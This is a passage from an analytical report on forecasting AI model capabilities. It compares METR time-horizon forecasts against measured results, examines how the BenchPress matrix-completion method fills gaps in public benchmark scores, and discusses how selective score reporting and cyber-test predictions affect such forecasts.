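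METR published its own results for the two models that same day. On March 3 it corrected them to 12.0 hours for Opus and 5.8 hours for Codex, because its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models. METR reports that the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the first figure for Opus can't have been much above 15 hours.

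The forecaster's estimates were 27% too low for Opus and 42% too high for Codex. The original regression had ranked the two models correctly, but refitting it with more data reversed their order. Lowering the Opus estimate to allow for cherry-picking moved it further from METR's figure. Opus was at least as good at METR's tasks as its published scores suggested, although it was reasonable to suspect selective reporting.

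However, METR's figure for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon fell from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. The forecast of 8.7 hours lies between the two figures, so whether it was too low or too high depends on whether the public tasks are counted.

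### Two forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview

Donahue wrote his forecast for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic published the model's system card. Using 14 models from the reasoning-model era, he predicted a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours.

Alexander Barry, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, instead used Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. Its values aren't comparable with those of Epoch's public ECI, so he couldn't use a line fitted to the ECI. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Barry (2026) fitted a new line to the AECI values of earlier models and METR's time horizons for them. Anthropic had published the index only as a chart, so he read the values off the chart.

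He predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview. For Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic released soon afterwards, he predicted 18.8 and 2.6 hours.

Anthropic's chart mistakenly set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, while Epoch uses the June version. Anthropic corrected this in the system card for Opus 4.7. The error changed the labels on the scale but didn't affect the forecast in hours. It would matter if someone took the old models' scores from one chart and the new model's score from the other.

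Both indices put Mythos roughly 10 to 15 points above Opus 4.6, yet Barry's 50% forecast is two and a half times as long as Donahue's. Part of the difference arises because Donahue's line, which includes OpenAI and Google models, gives Opus 4.6 about 9 hours instead of the measured 12. Most of the rest comes from the slope, since it takes about 11 points to double the horizon on Donahue's scale, while the AECI values he quotes imply about 8 for Claude models. Donahue suggests that Anthropic may have optimised Opus 4.6 for long autonomous tasks. If so, and if Mythos continued the pattern, Barry was right to use Anthropic's own models.

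The AECI also changed after the forecast. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it computed that model's index from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. Because all the values on the chart had moved slightly, Barry infers in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that Anthropic had recomputed them all on the smaller set. He refitted his line and got 33.8 and 4.6 hours for Mythos, about 16% less than before. The model and METR's data were the same, so the whole change came from which benchmarks went into the index and perhaps from reading values off the new chart.

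METR published its result on May 8. It estimated the 50% horizon of "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" at 16 hours or more, which is beyond what the suite can measure reliably, and the 80% horizon at 3 h 06 min.

| Model | Forecast | Predicted 50% / 80% horizon | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Forum, February 2026 | 8.25 h / none | 5.8 h / 0.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Forum, February 2026 | 8.7 h / none | 12.0 h / 1.2 h |
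| Claude Mythos Preview | Donahue, April 2026 | 16.4 h / 2.7 h | At least 16 h / 3.1 h (early version) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Barry, first forecast | 40.3 h / 5.5 h | At least 16 h / 3.1 h (early version) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Barry, revised after METR's result | 33.8 h / 4.6 h | At least 16 h / 3.1 h (early version) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Barry, revised | 15.4 h / 2.2 h | None by mid-August 2026 |
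| Claude Opus 4.8 | Barry | 20.0 h / 2.8 h | None by mid-August 2026 |

### What an R² above 0.99 is worth

Barry reports an R² above 0.99 for the 50% line. R² compares the errors with the spread of the data, and METR's 50% horizons for Claude models range from 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of 180. With a spread that wide, nearly any curve that rises steadily over time will have a high R².

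Donahue lists METR's horizons for eight Claude models. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those horizons, with release date as the only predictor, has an R² of 0.98. Extended to April 7, 2026, the line predicts a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.2 hours. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the version it tested. Donahue's estimate of 2.7 hours was closest to that, followed by the line's 2.2 and then Barry's 4.6 and 5.5.

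A prediction can also have a wide interval even when R² is high. Suppose that Barry's cohort was those same eight models and that the R² was exactly 0.99. The scatter around the line would then be about 20%. For a model as far beyond the cohort as Mythos, the usual formula gives a 95% prediction interval of roughly 22 to 74 hours around the predicted 40.3 hours. An equally close fit for the 80% horizon would give 3 to 10 hours, which would just include METR's 3.1 hours. Both intervals assume that the relation is still a straight line beyond the last known model.

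The known models don't settle the shape of the relation. Donahue fitted six shapes to his 19 models, and all had an R² above 0.9:

| Shape of the fit | R² | Predicted 50% horizon for Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.978 | 7.7 h |
| Piecewise straight line | 0.972 | 16.8 h |
| S-curve | 0.970 | 11.8 h |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 27.1 h |
| Straight line | 0.946 | 15.9 h |
| Power law | 0.906 | 10.1 h |

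The cubic fits the known points best and gives the lowest forecast, less than half of METR's lower bound. It is the most flexible curve, so it fits the noise in the known points and then bends the wrong way after the last one.

There is also some reason to expect the trend to bend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time humans take to do it. It found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the older cohort moved through that easier range, so a straight line fitted to data that includes those models will tend to be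 too steep and overestimate the horizons of later ones.

Donahue's line for reasoning-era models had a median error of 9% when he hid one model at a time, but the fit usually included models released after the hidden one. A stricter test fits a line to only the 12 models in his table released from September 2024 to December 2025. That line predicts 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 27% too low, and 7.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is 22% too high. Repeating the best earlier result, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, would have been almost exactly right for Codex but about half the true figure for Opus.

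### An earlier version of the model

Barry's forecast of Mythos's 80% time horizon was 77% too high, and his revised forecast was still 48% too high. Barry replies that METR tested a version from February or March, while the AECI values describe the version Anthropic launched on April 7. METR labeled the version it tested "early", which is consistent with his explanation.

Barry cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested both versions and found a substantial gap between them on some of its cyber tests. He considers a similar gap plausible for software engineering, which makes up much of METR's suite, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

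The gap would have to be fairly large. Going from 3.1 hours to 4.6 takes about 0.6 of a doubling, and going to 5.5 takes about 0.8, which is two to three months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Epoch's cyber index suggests that a gap of this size is possible, though the intervals are wide. On that index, the April version was about four months further ahead of trend than GPT-5.5, which was very close to the early version. The mismatch could account for the whole miss, but only if the launch version improved about as much at software as at hacking. The forecast of 5.5 hours can't be confirmed or refuted until METR publishes a result for the launch version.

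The same reply counts against Donahue's forecast. His 2.7 hours is close to METR's 3.1, but he too relied on the April version's scores. If that version's true 80% horizon is 5 hours, his forecast was about half the right figure, and it looked accurate only because METR had tested a weaker model.

The mismatch can also affect later forecasts. A forecaster might add Mythos to the reference cohort by pairing the April version's AECI with METR's horizon for the early version. That point would be too low and would pull down the forecasts for Opus 4.8 and later models. The mistake is easy to make because the two numbers appear under nearly the same name.

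### Too few long tasks

Testing the launch version would remove the checkpoint problem, but METR's suite still couldn't settle the 50% forecasts. If two models had the same slope as Opus 4.6 but horizons of 20 and 40 hours, METR's curve would predict success rates of 53% and 63% on 16-hour tasks, and 44% and 54% on 30-hour tasks. The suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, so a gap of 10 percentage points means the models would differ by about half a task on average.

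More attempts at the same five tasks would hardly help. The information comes mainly from the number of different tasks, because a model tends to get the same result each time it attempts a given task. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

With so little evidence from long tasks, results on easy tasks influence the estimated horizon. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail very short tasks. When the model does fail a few, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. METR tested this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better.

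The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4 of the true length. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks recorded as longest, which inflates the estimated time horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowers the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR warns against relying on it.

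An error that affects all models equally harms a forecast less than errors at the top of the suite, which affect mainly the newest models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every horizon in the cohort is too long by the same factor, the regression's prediction will be too long by that factor too, and METR's next result will agree with it.

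The 80% horizon is easier to check. Even Barry's higher forecast of 5.5 hours is well within the range the suite covers, as he pointed out before METR published its result. But for recent models, reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. It was also less stable than the 50% horizon in Donahue's fits, where the straight line gave 2.7 hours for Mythos and the quadratic gave 1.4.

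In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) had already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On November 20 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended.

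Testing the 50% forecasts requires longer tasks, but a forecast fitted to the old suite isn't directly comparable with a result from a new one. When METR last changed its suite, in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the estimates changed (METR, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose by nearly 50%, from about 2 h 17 min on the old suite to 3 h 23 min on the new one after the March correction, though the model itself hadn't changed. Judging whether 34 or 40 hours was right would therefore require refitting Barry's line to the earlier models' new horizons.

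### Horizons quoted without a measurement

People still convert the AECI into hours for models that METR has not measured. Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which uses the AECI to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such tasks are longer than any in the suite used to measure the horizons for Barry's line.

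The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the AECI of Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Time horizons would then also double almost twice as fast, but only if each AECI point still corresponds to the same proportional increase in horizon as it did for earlier models. Anthropic warned in the Mythos system card that few benchmarks are hard enough to place such a model precisely on the index.

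Naam objects to these conversions on other grounds, comparing them with data from OpenAI and Google on how often their models complete real tasks inside the companies. He estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about 9 minutes long at Google. The horizons converted from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The regression predicts METR's result, not performance on the work of a company's researchers, so this gap doesn't show that it fails. Unlike much real research, METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR also times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster.

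## BenchPress: filling the gaps in a table of public scores

The forecasts of METR's time horizons needed a regression built for that one measure. Matrix completion covers every test at once by estimating the missing scores in a table of models and benchmarks from the pattern in the known scores. Film websites use similar mathematics to guess how a viewer would rate a film from that viewer's other ratings and those of people with similar tastes.

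Zeng and Papailiopoulos, of Microsoft Research, apply the idea to AI models in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026). Their method, BenchPress, is meant to save developers the cost of running every benchmark on every model. An outsider could also use it to estimate a score that a developer has but hasn't published.

### Where the scores came from

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a few well-known models from early 2026. They collected every score in the models' release posts, system cards and technical reports, did the same for each competing model mentioned there, and continued until they found no new models. They then added scores from public leaderboards. The resulting table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells had a score.

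To get a denser table, BenchPress merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 known scores and benchmarks with at least 8. That left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells. Merging also made the back-tests fairer. If a model had separate rows for high and medium reasoning effort, a method could predict either row by nearly copying the other.

Model developers published about four in five of the scores. They use different prompts, tools and computing budgets, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the software that runs a test can move a score by more than 5 points. A method fitted to this table can't be much more accurate than the scores in it.

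### From seed scores to a prediction

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to its logit:

x = ln(s / (100 − s))

This spreads out the scores near 0 and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the logit, while going from 95% to 98% adds 0.9. Working in logits also keeps the final prediction between 0 and 100%.

Next, BenchPress standardizes each benchmark's column by subtracting the column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model, whether the benchmark is easy or hard. The method then fits this formula to the known scores:

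x̂ = g + a + b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Here g is the average of the whole table, a is the model's offset (how far its average lies from g), and b is the benchmark's offset. The model also has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the benchmark has v₁ and v₂. Standardizing has already set every column's average to zero, so g and b are zero. The prediction is therefore the model's average standardized score plus a correction for how well it does on this kind of benchmark.

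BenchPress finds the u and v values by alternating least squares, starting from random values. It holds the models' values fixed and solves for the benchmark values that minimize the squared errors on the known scores. Then it holds the benchmarks' values fixed and solves for the models' values, and it repeats these two steps until the values settle. A penalty on large values keeps the correction small when a model or benchmark has few scores. BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts.

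In an invented example, a model scored 80% on one benchmark and 60% on another, which put it 1.0 and 0.8 standard deviations above average. Its offset is 0.9. The withheld test has an average logit of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so the offset alone gives

−1.5 + 0.9 × 1.25 ≈ −0.38

which converts back to 41%. Suppose that the fit gave the model the numbers 0.5 and −0.4, and the test 0.2 and −0.5. The correction is then 0.5 × 0.2 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 0.3. The model's standing on this test rises to 1.2, the logit to 0, and the prediction to 50%.

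### What "rank-2" means

In a rank-1 table, every cell is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, as in a multiplication table. In a rank-2 table, every cell is the sum of two such products. If the table of standardized scores is close to rank-2, two numbers per model are enough to reproduce nearly all of that model's scores, and a forecaster can estimate those numbers from a few seed scores.

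Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores and predicted them with a simpler matrix-completion method at different ranks. The error was lowest at rank 2. A close sibling of the target model in the table can make this test too easy, so they repeated it with the newest 17 models removed from the training table, predicting each one from older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was still best when they used logits, but ranks 1 to 3 were about equally good with raw percentages.

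BenchPress also found that two factors could explain 91% to 98% of the variation between models in blocks of the table without gaps. This is less striking than it sounds because the blocks are small. The block with the most benchmarks has 13 but covers only six models, and with six models, two factors always explain at least 40% of the variation, even if the scores are random. One factor alone explained 78% to 90%, so these blocks are better evidence for a general ability than for a second factor.

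Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, also found that a few factors capture most of the structure in a different table, with 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

The larger factor in the BenchPress table looks like general capability, since all 133 benchmarks have positive and fairly similar weights on it. The smaller factor has long-context and coding tests at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. CyberGym, the table's hacking test, is among the five benchmarks closest to the search-and-mathematics end. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier research that links the smaller factor to how much a model was trained on the relevant kind of task. If that is right, a developer can change a model's value on this factor by changing its training, and a forecaster will notice only if some of the seed scores depend on the factor.

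### Errors on randomly hidden scores

For the main back-test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random part of each model's scores, predicted them from the remaining scores, and repeated this with different random choices. BenchPress had a median absolute error of 4.6 points, less than half the 10 to 11 points from guessing each benchmark's average. This baseline is harder to beat than the one for the ECI, which was a single average for the whole table.

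The researchers tried 84 combinations of a transform and a prediction method. Some regressions from the most similar benchmarks or models did about as well as BenchPress, but they left 14% to 40% of the hidden cells blank because too few models or benchmarks overlapped. Those blank cells resemble the cells that matter for this report, because dangerous-capability tests usually have few public results.

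BenchPress's advantage over naive guesses varies with the data. On scores from HELM, a public leaderboard, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median. On Every Eval Ever, a community collection of results, the errors were 2.9 and 7.0 points, respectively. On the authors' own table, updated in August 2026 to 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.4 points.

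BenchPress also ranks models fairly well. It put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs without a tie. Many of these pairs are easy, since a 2026 model will usually beat one from 2024. Identifying the best models was harder. The predicted top 10% on a benchmark typically included 72% of the models that were actually in the top 10%. For a dangerous capability, a forecaster may mainly want to know whether a new model belongs in that group.

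### Errors on models released later

When half of a model's scores are hidden, BenchPress can still use the other half and the scores of the model's successors. To get closer to a real forecast, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose 27 target models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each target, they trained BenchPress only on models released earlier, revealed one, five or ten of the target's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median target had a median error of 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

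These figures make the predictions look more accurate than they are because BenchPress counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a target has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, ten of the 25 errors are zero by definition. The median is then the 13th smallest error, which is the third smallest of the 15 errors on hidden scores, or about their 17th percentile.

The distortion is worst for targets with few known scores. Grok 3 Beta had only 21, so when ten were revealed, its reported median error of 0.5 points was the smallest error among the 11 hidden scores.

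| Target model | Known scores | Median error, 1 seed | 5 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

The last three models had the most known scores, so the zeros affect them least. Even for these models, the ten-seed figures are only at about the 41st to 43rd percentile of the real errors, so the median error with ten seed scores is probably nearer 5 or 6 points than 2.57. The five-seed figure of 4.83 is less distorted, but for a target with 34 known scores, a typical number for the group, it is at about the 41st percentile.

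Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the five benchmarks that best predict all the others, and with these as seeds the median error was 3.93 points. They chose the five using the same scores that they then predicted, and the median again includes the seeds as perfect predictions. An outsider usually can't choose the seeds anyway, because the developer decides which scores to publish.

All 27 targets came out after reasoning models had arrived, so the test doesn't include the kind of change that can break a fitted relation. The targets closest to that change had some of the largest errors. With five seed scores, the median error was 7.2 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those two also had small cohorts, with 23 and 28 earlier models, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the new type of model.

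### Peers, recency and stronger models

Prediction error varied about 40-fold between models. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the table. A model's scores became harder to predict when they removed its close peers (models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with its own) or hid more of its own scores. They also predicted the scores of the newest third of the models, with three seed scores each, from either the oldest third or the middle third. Predictions from the middle third were more accurate.

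Scores were easier to predict on benchmarks with many known results and at least one closely correlated benchmark, and harder to predict where models' scores varied widely. Removing the other benchmarks in the same category made no detectable difference. So a forecaster might not need other cyber scores to predict a cyber score, but the test covered 43 benchmarks of many kinds and wasn't designed to answer that question.

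Removing all models from the target's own developer had no clear effect either. The two p-values, 0.011 and 0.094, were both above the 0.01 threshold the authors had set, so this is only weak evidence against the developer-specific patterns that Burnham found in the data behind the ECI.

High correlations between individual benchmarks can be misleading when few models have scores on both. In this table, the typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its closest neighbour, but some of these correlations are based on only five models. For example, a set of office tasks and a web-search test have a correlation of 0.99 across the five leading models that took both, because the strongest of them tended to score highest on both.

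A model stronger than every earlier one has no close peer. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied a related problem: predicting a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to a small sample of the questions. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that when the target model was stronger than the models used to fit the methods, accuracy fell markedly and few methods beat a simple baseline.

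Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept this limit, writing that predicting a genuinely stronger model's scores from those of weaker models is outside BenchPress's scope and better suited to observational scaling laws. That older method summarizes each model by a few capability values from a fixed set of benchmarks, then fits a curve from those values to the target test. It did worse than BenchPress on the BenchPress table, with a median error of 5.9 points, but it needs a nearly complete block of scores, which the table doesn't have.

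### How far to trust one prediction

A forecaster can learn little about one particular cell from the median error for the whole table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore trained a small neural network to predict how large BenchPress's error will be on each cell, expressed as a risk value. Its inputs include how much other prediction methods disagree about the cell, how many scores the model and the benchmark have, and how similar their closest neighbours are. Among the 20% of cells with the lowest risk, the median error was 1.8 points. They also convert the risk into a trust score, the probability that the prediction is within a chosen number of points of the true score. They estimate this probability by counting how often predictions with similar risk were that close.

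They use the same risk value to build a conformal interval. They take scores whose true values they know, divide each prediction's error by its risk, and find the number q that 90% of these ratios don't exceed. The interval for a new cell is then

prediction ± q × risk

If q is 2.7 and the cell's risk is 5, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 13.5 points, so a prediction of 40% has an interval from about 27% to 54%. That 27-point width is typical of the paper's 90% intervals and is much wider than a median error of 4.6 might suggest.

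This method works even if the risk estimates are poor or the errors don't follow a bell curve. It does need the new score to be exchangeable with the known ones, which means the new ratio is equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones. The new ratio then has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90%. If the new model is unlike the cohort, or if its score is missing because it was unusually high, the ratio is more likely to be near the top and the 90% chance no longer holds.

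Even if the scores are exchangeable, the 90% coverage is an average over all cells. An interval method could cover 95% of ordinary models' scores but only 50% of new leading models' scores and still reach its target, because there are few leading models.

The intervals are also wide when few models have taken the test. In an experiment on 23 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many models' scores they revealed for each one. The typical 80% interval was 23 points wide with 20 scores revealed and 32 points wide with five, a realistic number for a developer's private test.

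### Asking a language model instead

A forecaster could also ask a language model to predict the missing score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the target model's known scores and those of its five closest peers, including the peers' results on the hidden test. The median error was 3.50 points, lower than BenchPress's 4.63. When they replaced the names of models and benchmarks with neutral labels, the error rose to 4.70.

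There are two possible reasons the names helped. GPT-5.5 may have used background facts about a model, such as its developer's focus on coding. It may also have memorized the hidden score during training, since every score in the table was public. Memorization can't help predict a score that nobody has published, so names could improve predictions of withheld scores by anywhere from nothing to most of the 1.2-point gap.

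Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) controlled for memory in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They collected 2,290 results from research papers and wrote a description of each test and how the researchers ran it, leaving out the test's name and any scores. Language models then predicted each result from the description alone. On results from 2025, which were too recent for the training data, GPT-5 had a mean error of 14.6 points, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average of all the results. GPT-5 did about as well on older results, so memory doesn't seem to explain its performance.

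When GPT-5 was highly confident, its mean error fell to 9.9 points. On a subset that human experts also forecast, GPT-5's mean error was 13.6 points and the experts' was 19.6. These errors aren't directly comparable with BenchPress's much smaller ones, because they are means, which large misses raise, and GPT-5 had no seed scores. Park and colleagues didn't test their approach on dangerous capabilities, but it could be useful for a new dangerous-capability test that no earlier model has taken, where BenchPress has nothing to fit.

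### From published scores to withheld ones

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid only published scores in their back-tests. To apply their error figures to a withheld score, we have to assume that withheld scores are like published ones, after accounting for what the table shows about the model.

This is probably reasonable for most of the gaps in the table. Most models from 2024 have no score on a 2026 mathematics contest because of their age rather than how well they would have done. Statisticians call such scores missing at random, meaning that the chance of a gap depends only on information we have.

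An invented example shows what goes wrong when scores are missing not at random, so that the chance of a gap still depends on the missing score itself. Among models with a certain set of seed scores, half would score 30% on a cyber test and half would score 50%. Developers publish 90% of the low scores but only 30% of the high ones, because a high score is alarming. The published scores then average

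(0.9 × 30 + 0.3 × 50) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 35%

and a method fitted to them predicts 35% for every such model. The withheld scores average

(0.1 × 30 + 0.7 × 50) / (0.1 + 0.7) = 47.5%

so the prediction is on average 12.5 points too low. A back-test doesn't reveal this. Three quarters of the published scores are 30%, so the back-test reports a median error of 5 points. Seven eighths of the withheld scores are 50%, so the median error on those is 15. An interval of 35 ± 5 would contain 75% of the published scores and only 12.5% of the withheld ones.

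More published scores would not help. With a million of them, the forecaster would know very precisely that the published average is 35%, but the same scores could also have come from a world in which developers publish at random, three quarters of the models score 30%, and the withheld scores average 35% too.

The bias can also make predictions too high. A developer that wants to advertise its model's hacking skill to security firms might publish high scores and leave out low ones. This motive seems the more natural one for ordinary benchmarks. Because the bias can go either way, a forecaster can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every prediction of a withheld score.

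Refusals create gaps within a single test. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all these kinds of gap in tables of models' answers to individual questions. It lists safety refusals as one cause of answers missing completely at random, but also gives questions that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of answers missing not at random. The second description fits dangerous-capability tests better, because a model is likely to refuse the most hazardous questions most often. Its score on the questions it answered may then differ from the score it could have achieved on the rest.

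A back-test on published scores may also favour the wrong method. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compares ten ways of filling gaps in opinion surveys. When answers were missing at random, two measures of prediction quality ranked the methods in much the same order as absolute error, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.83. When answers were missing not at random, the correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.01. The study covers only surveys, but the same could happen with benchmark scores when a forecaster picks the method that does best on the published cells.

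Researchers can at least measure how badly a method would do under a particular kind of selection. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a study of disaster preparedness, took 189 people's known answers and deleted more of them for people who were less prepared. This let the researchers compare the filled-in answers with the true ones and see whether the errors leaned in one direction. Someone could do the same with BenchPress by hiding mainly the highest scores on a benchmark instead of random ones. This would show how much a given amount of selection affects the predictions, but not how selectively developers actually report scores.

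Independent leaderboards offer a more direct check. The BenchPress table records where each score came from, so a forecaster could look for scores that a leaderboard published and the developer left out of its own report. If BenchPress's predictions for those scores were consistently too high or too low, that would be evidence of selective reporting. This wouldn't work for most weapons tests, which have no such leaderboards.

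### The one hacking test in the table

CyberGym is the only benchmark in the table that tests a clearly dangerous capability. The model gets a description of a known software vulnerability and the unpatched code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. According to *benchpress score matrix*, the released version of the table, the input must not also trigger the flaw in the fixed version of the software. *CyberGym* describes 1,507 such vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, and the best systems succeeded on about 20% at its launch.

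Zeng and Papailiopoulos give no separate error for CyberGym in their text or tables. Of the 49 benchmarks they analysed individually, 35 had a median error below 15% of the true score. CyberGym may be harder to predict than average because it is near one end of the second factor, so a model's general capability is not enough to predict its score, and because the table's rules guarantee only eight known results.

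The table also includes a suite of safety tests, which concern a model's behaviour more than its abilities. Of the 132 benchmarks with enough data to compare, this suite correlated least with its closest match, a coding test (0.62). The table contains no virology test, METR time horizon or test of scheming, so BenchPress's error figures do not apply directly to those.

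## Cyber and research-agent scores predicted from rankings and release dates

The ECI and BenchPress both start from the target model's published scores. If the developer has published none, a forecaster has to use weaker evidence. The release date is usually available, and outside researchers sometimes estimate how much computing power went into training. If the public can use the model, there may also be a ranking based on which models' answers people prefer.

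### Six routes to a score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting a model's benchmark score from its release date or training compute. Two of them fit a curve directly from one of these inputs to the score. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then use that measure to predict the score.

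One such measure is PC-1, the first principal component of a model's scores on other benchmarks. This is the same kind of weighted sum that Burnham found in the data behind the ECI. The other is the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The ratings work as in chess. Under the usual formula, the chance that users prefer model A to model B is

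P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that users prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time, and a lead of 25 points means 54%. Only differences matter, so a rating of 1300 has no meaning outside the pool of models it came from.

Training compute needs adjusting before it can be used to compare models. Developers often train a small model on more data than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used the smallest amount of compute that could have produced an equally good model, according to a published formula. Their figure covers only pre-training, not the later training that teaches a model to reason at length.

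In the two-step methods, the first step is a straight line from date or compute to PC-1 or the rating. The researchers fitted it only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. The second step is a sigmoid, the same S-curve as in the ECI:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aR + b)))

Here R is the rating or PC-1, and a and b are numbers fitted to all the models, including the weaker ones.

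In an invented example, the leading model is rated 1300, and the top rating rises by 100 points a year. On a cyber test, a is 0.02 and b is −28, which puts the 50% mark at a rating of 1400. The forecast score is 12% for today's leading model and 50% for next year's. If next year's leader is rated 1425 instead, the curve gives 62%. That 25-point difference in rating would barely show in users' choices, but it moves the predicted score by 12 percentage points.

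### Errors in the back-test

Pimpale and colleagues tested the six methods on 38 models and six exam-style benchmarks from a public leaderboard of open models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first using methods fitted only on the groups before it. The table gives the root mean square error on frontier models, in percentage points. This measure gives large misses more weight than the median error does.

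| Intermediate measure | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Few of the models were on the frontier, so the gap between 8.2 and 9.5 means little. For their forecasts, the researchers predicted a model's rating from its release date, then its score from that rating. They chose this method because nearly every leading model has a rating, while developers no longer publish training compute and may not have run the benchmarks behind PC-1.

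They also tested the second step alone, for all models, using the true ratings. The error was 8.0 points, compared with 14.6 when they predicted scores from release date only. Release dates predict scores poorly here because developers release small and large models in the same month. A forecaster whose target model already has a rating should therefore use that rating instead of one predicted from the date.

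The back-test still only weakly supports a long-range forecast of a cyber score. Some of its test windows covered only two months, while the forecasts extended almost a year ahead. None of the six benchmarks required a model to act as an agent, using tools over many steps. The comparison also includes no naive baseline, such as assuming the best earlier score won't change.

### Forecasts for January 2026

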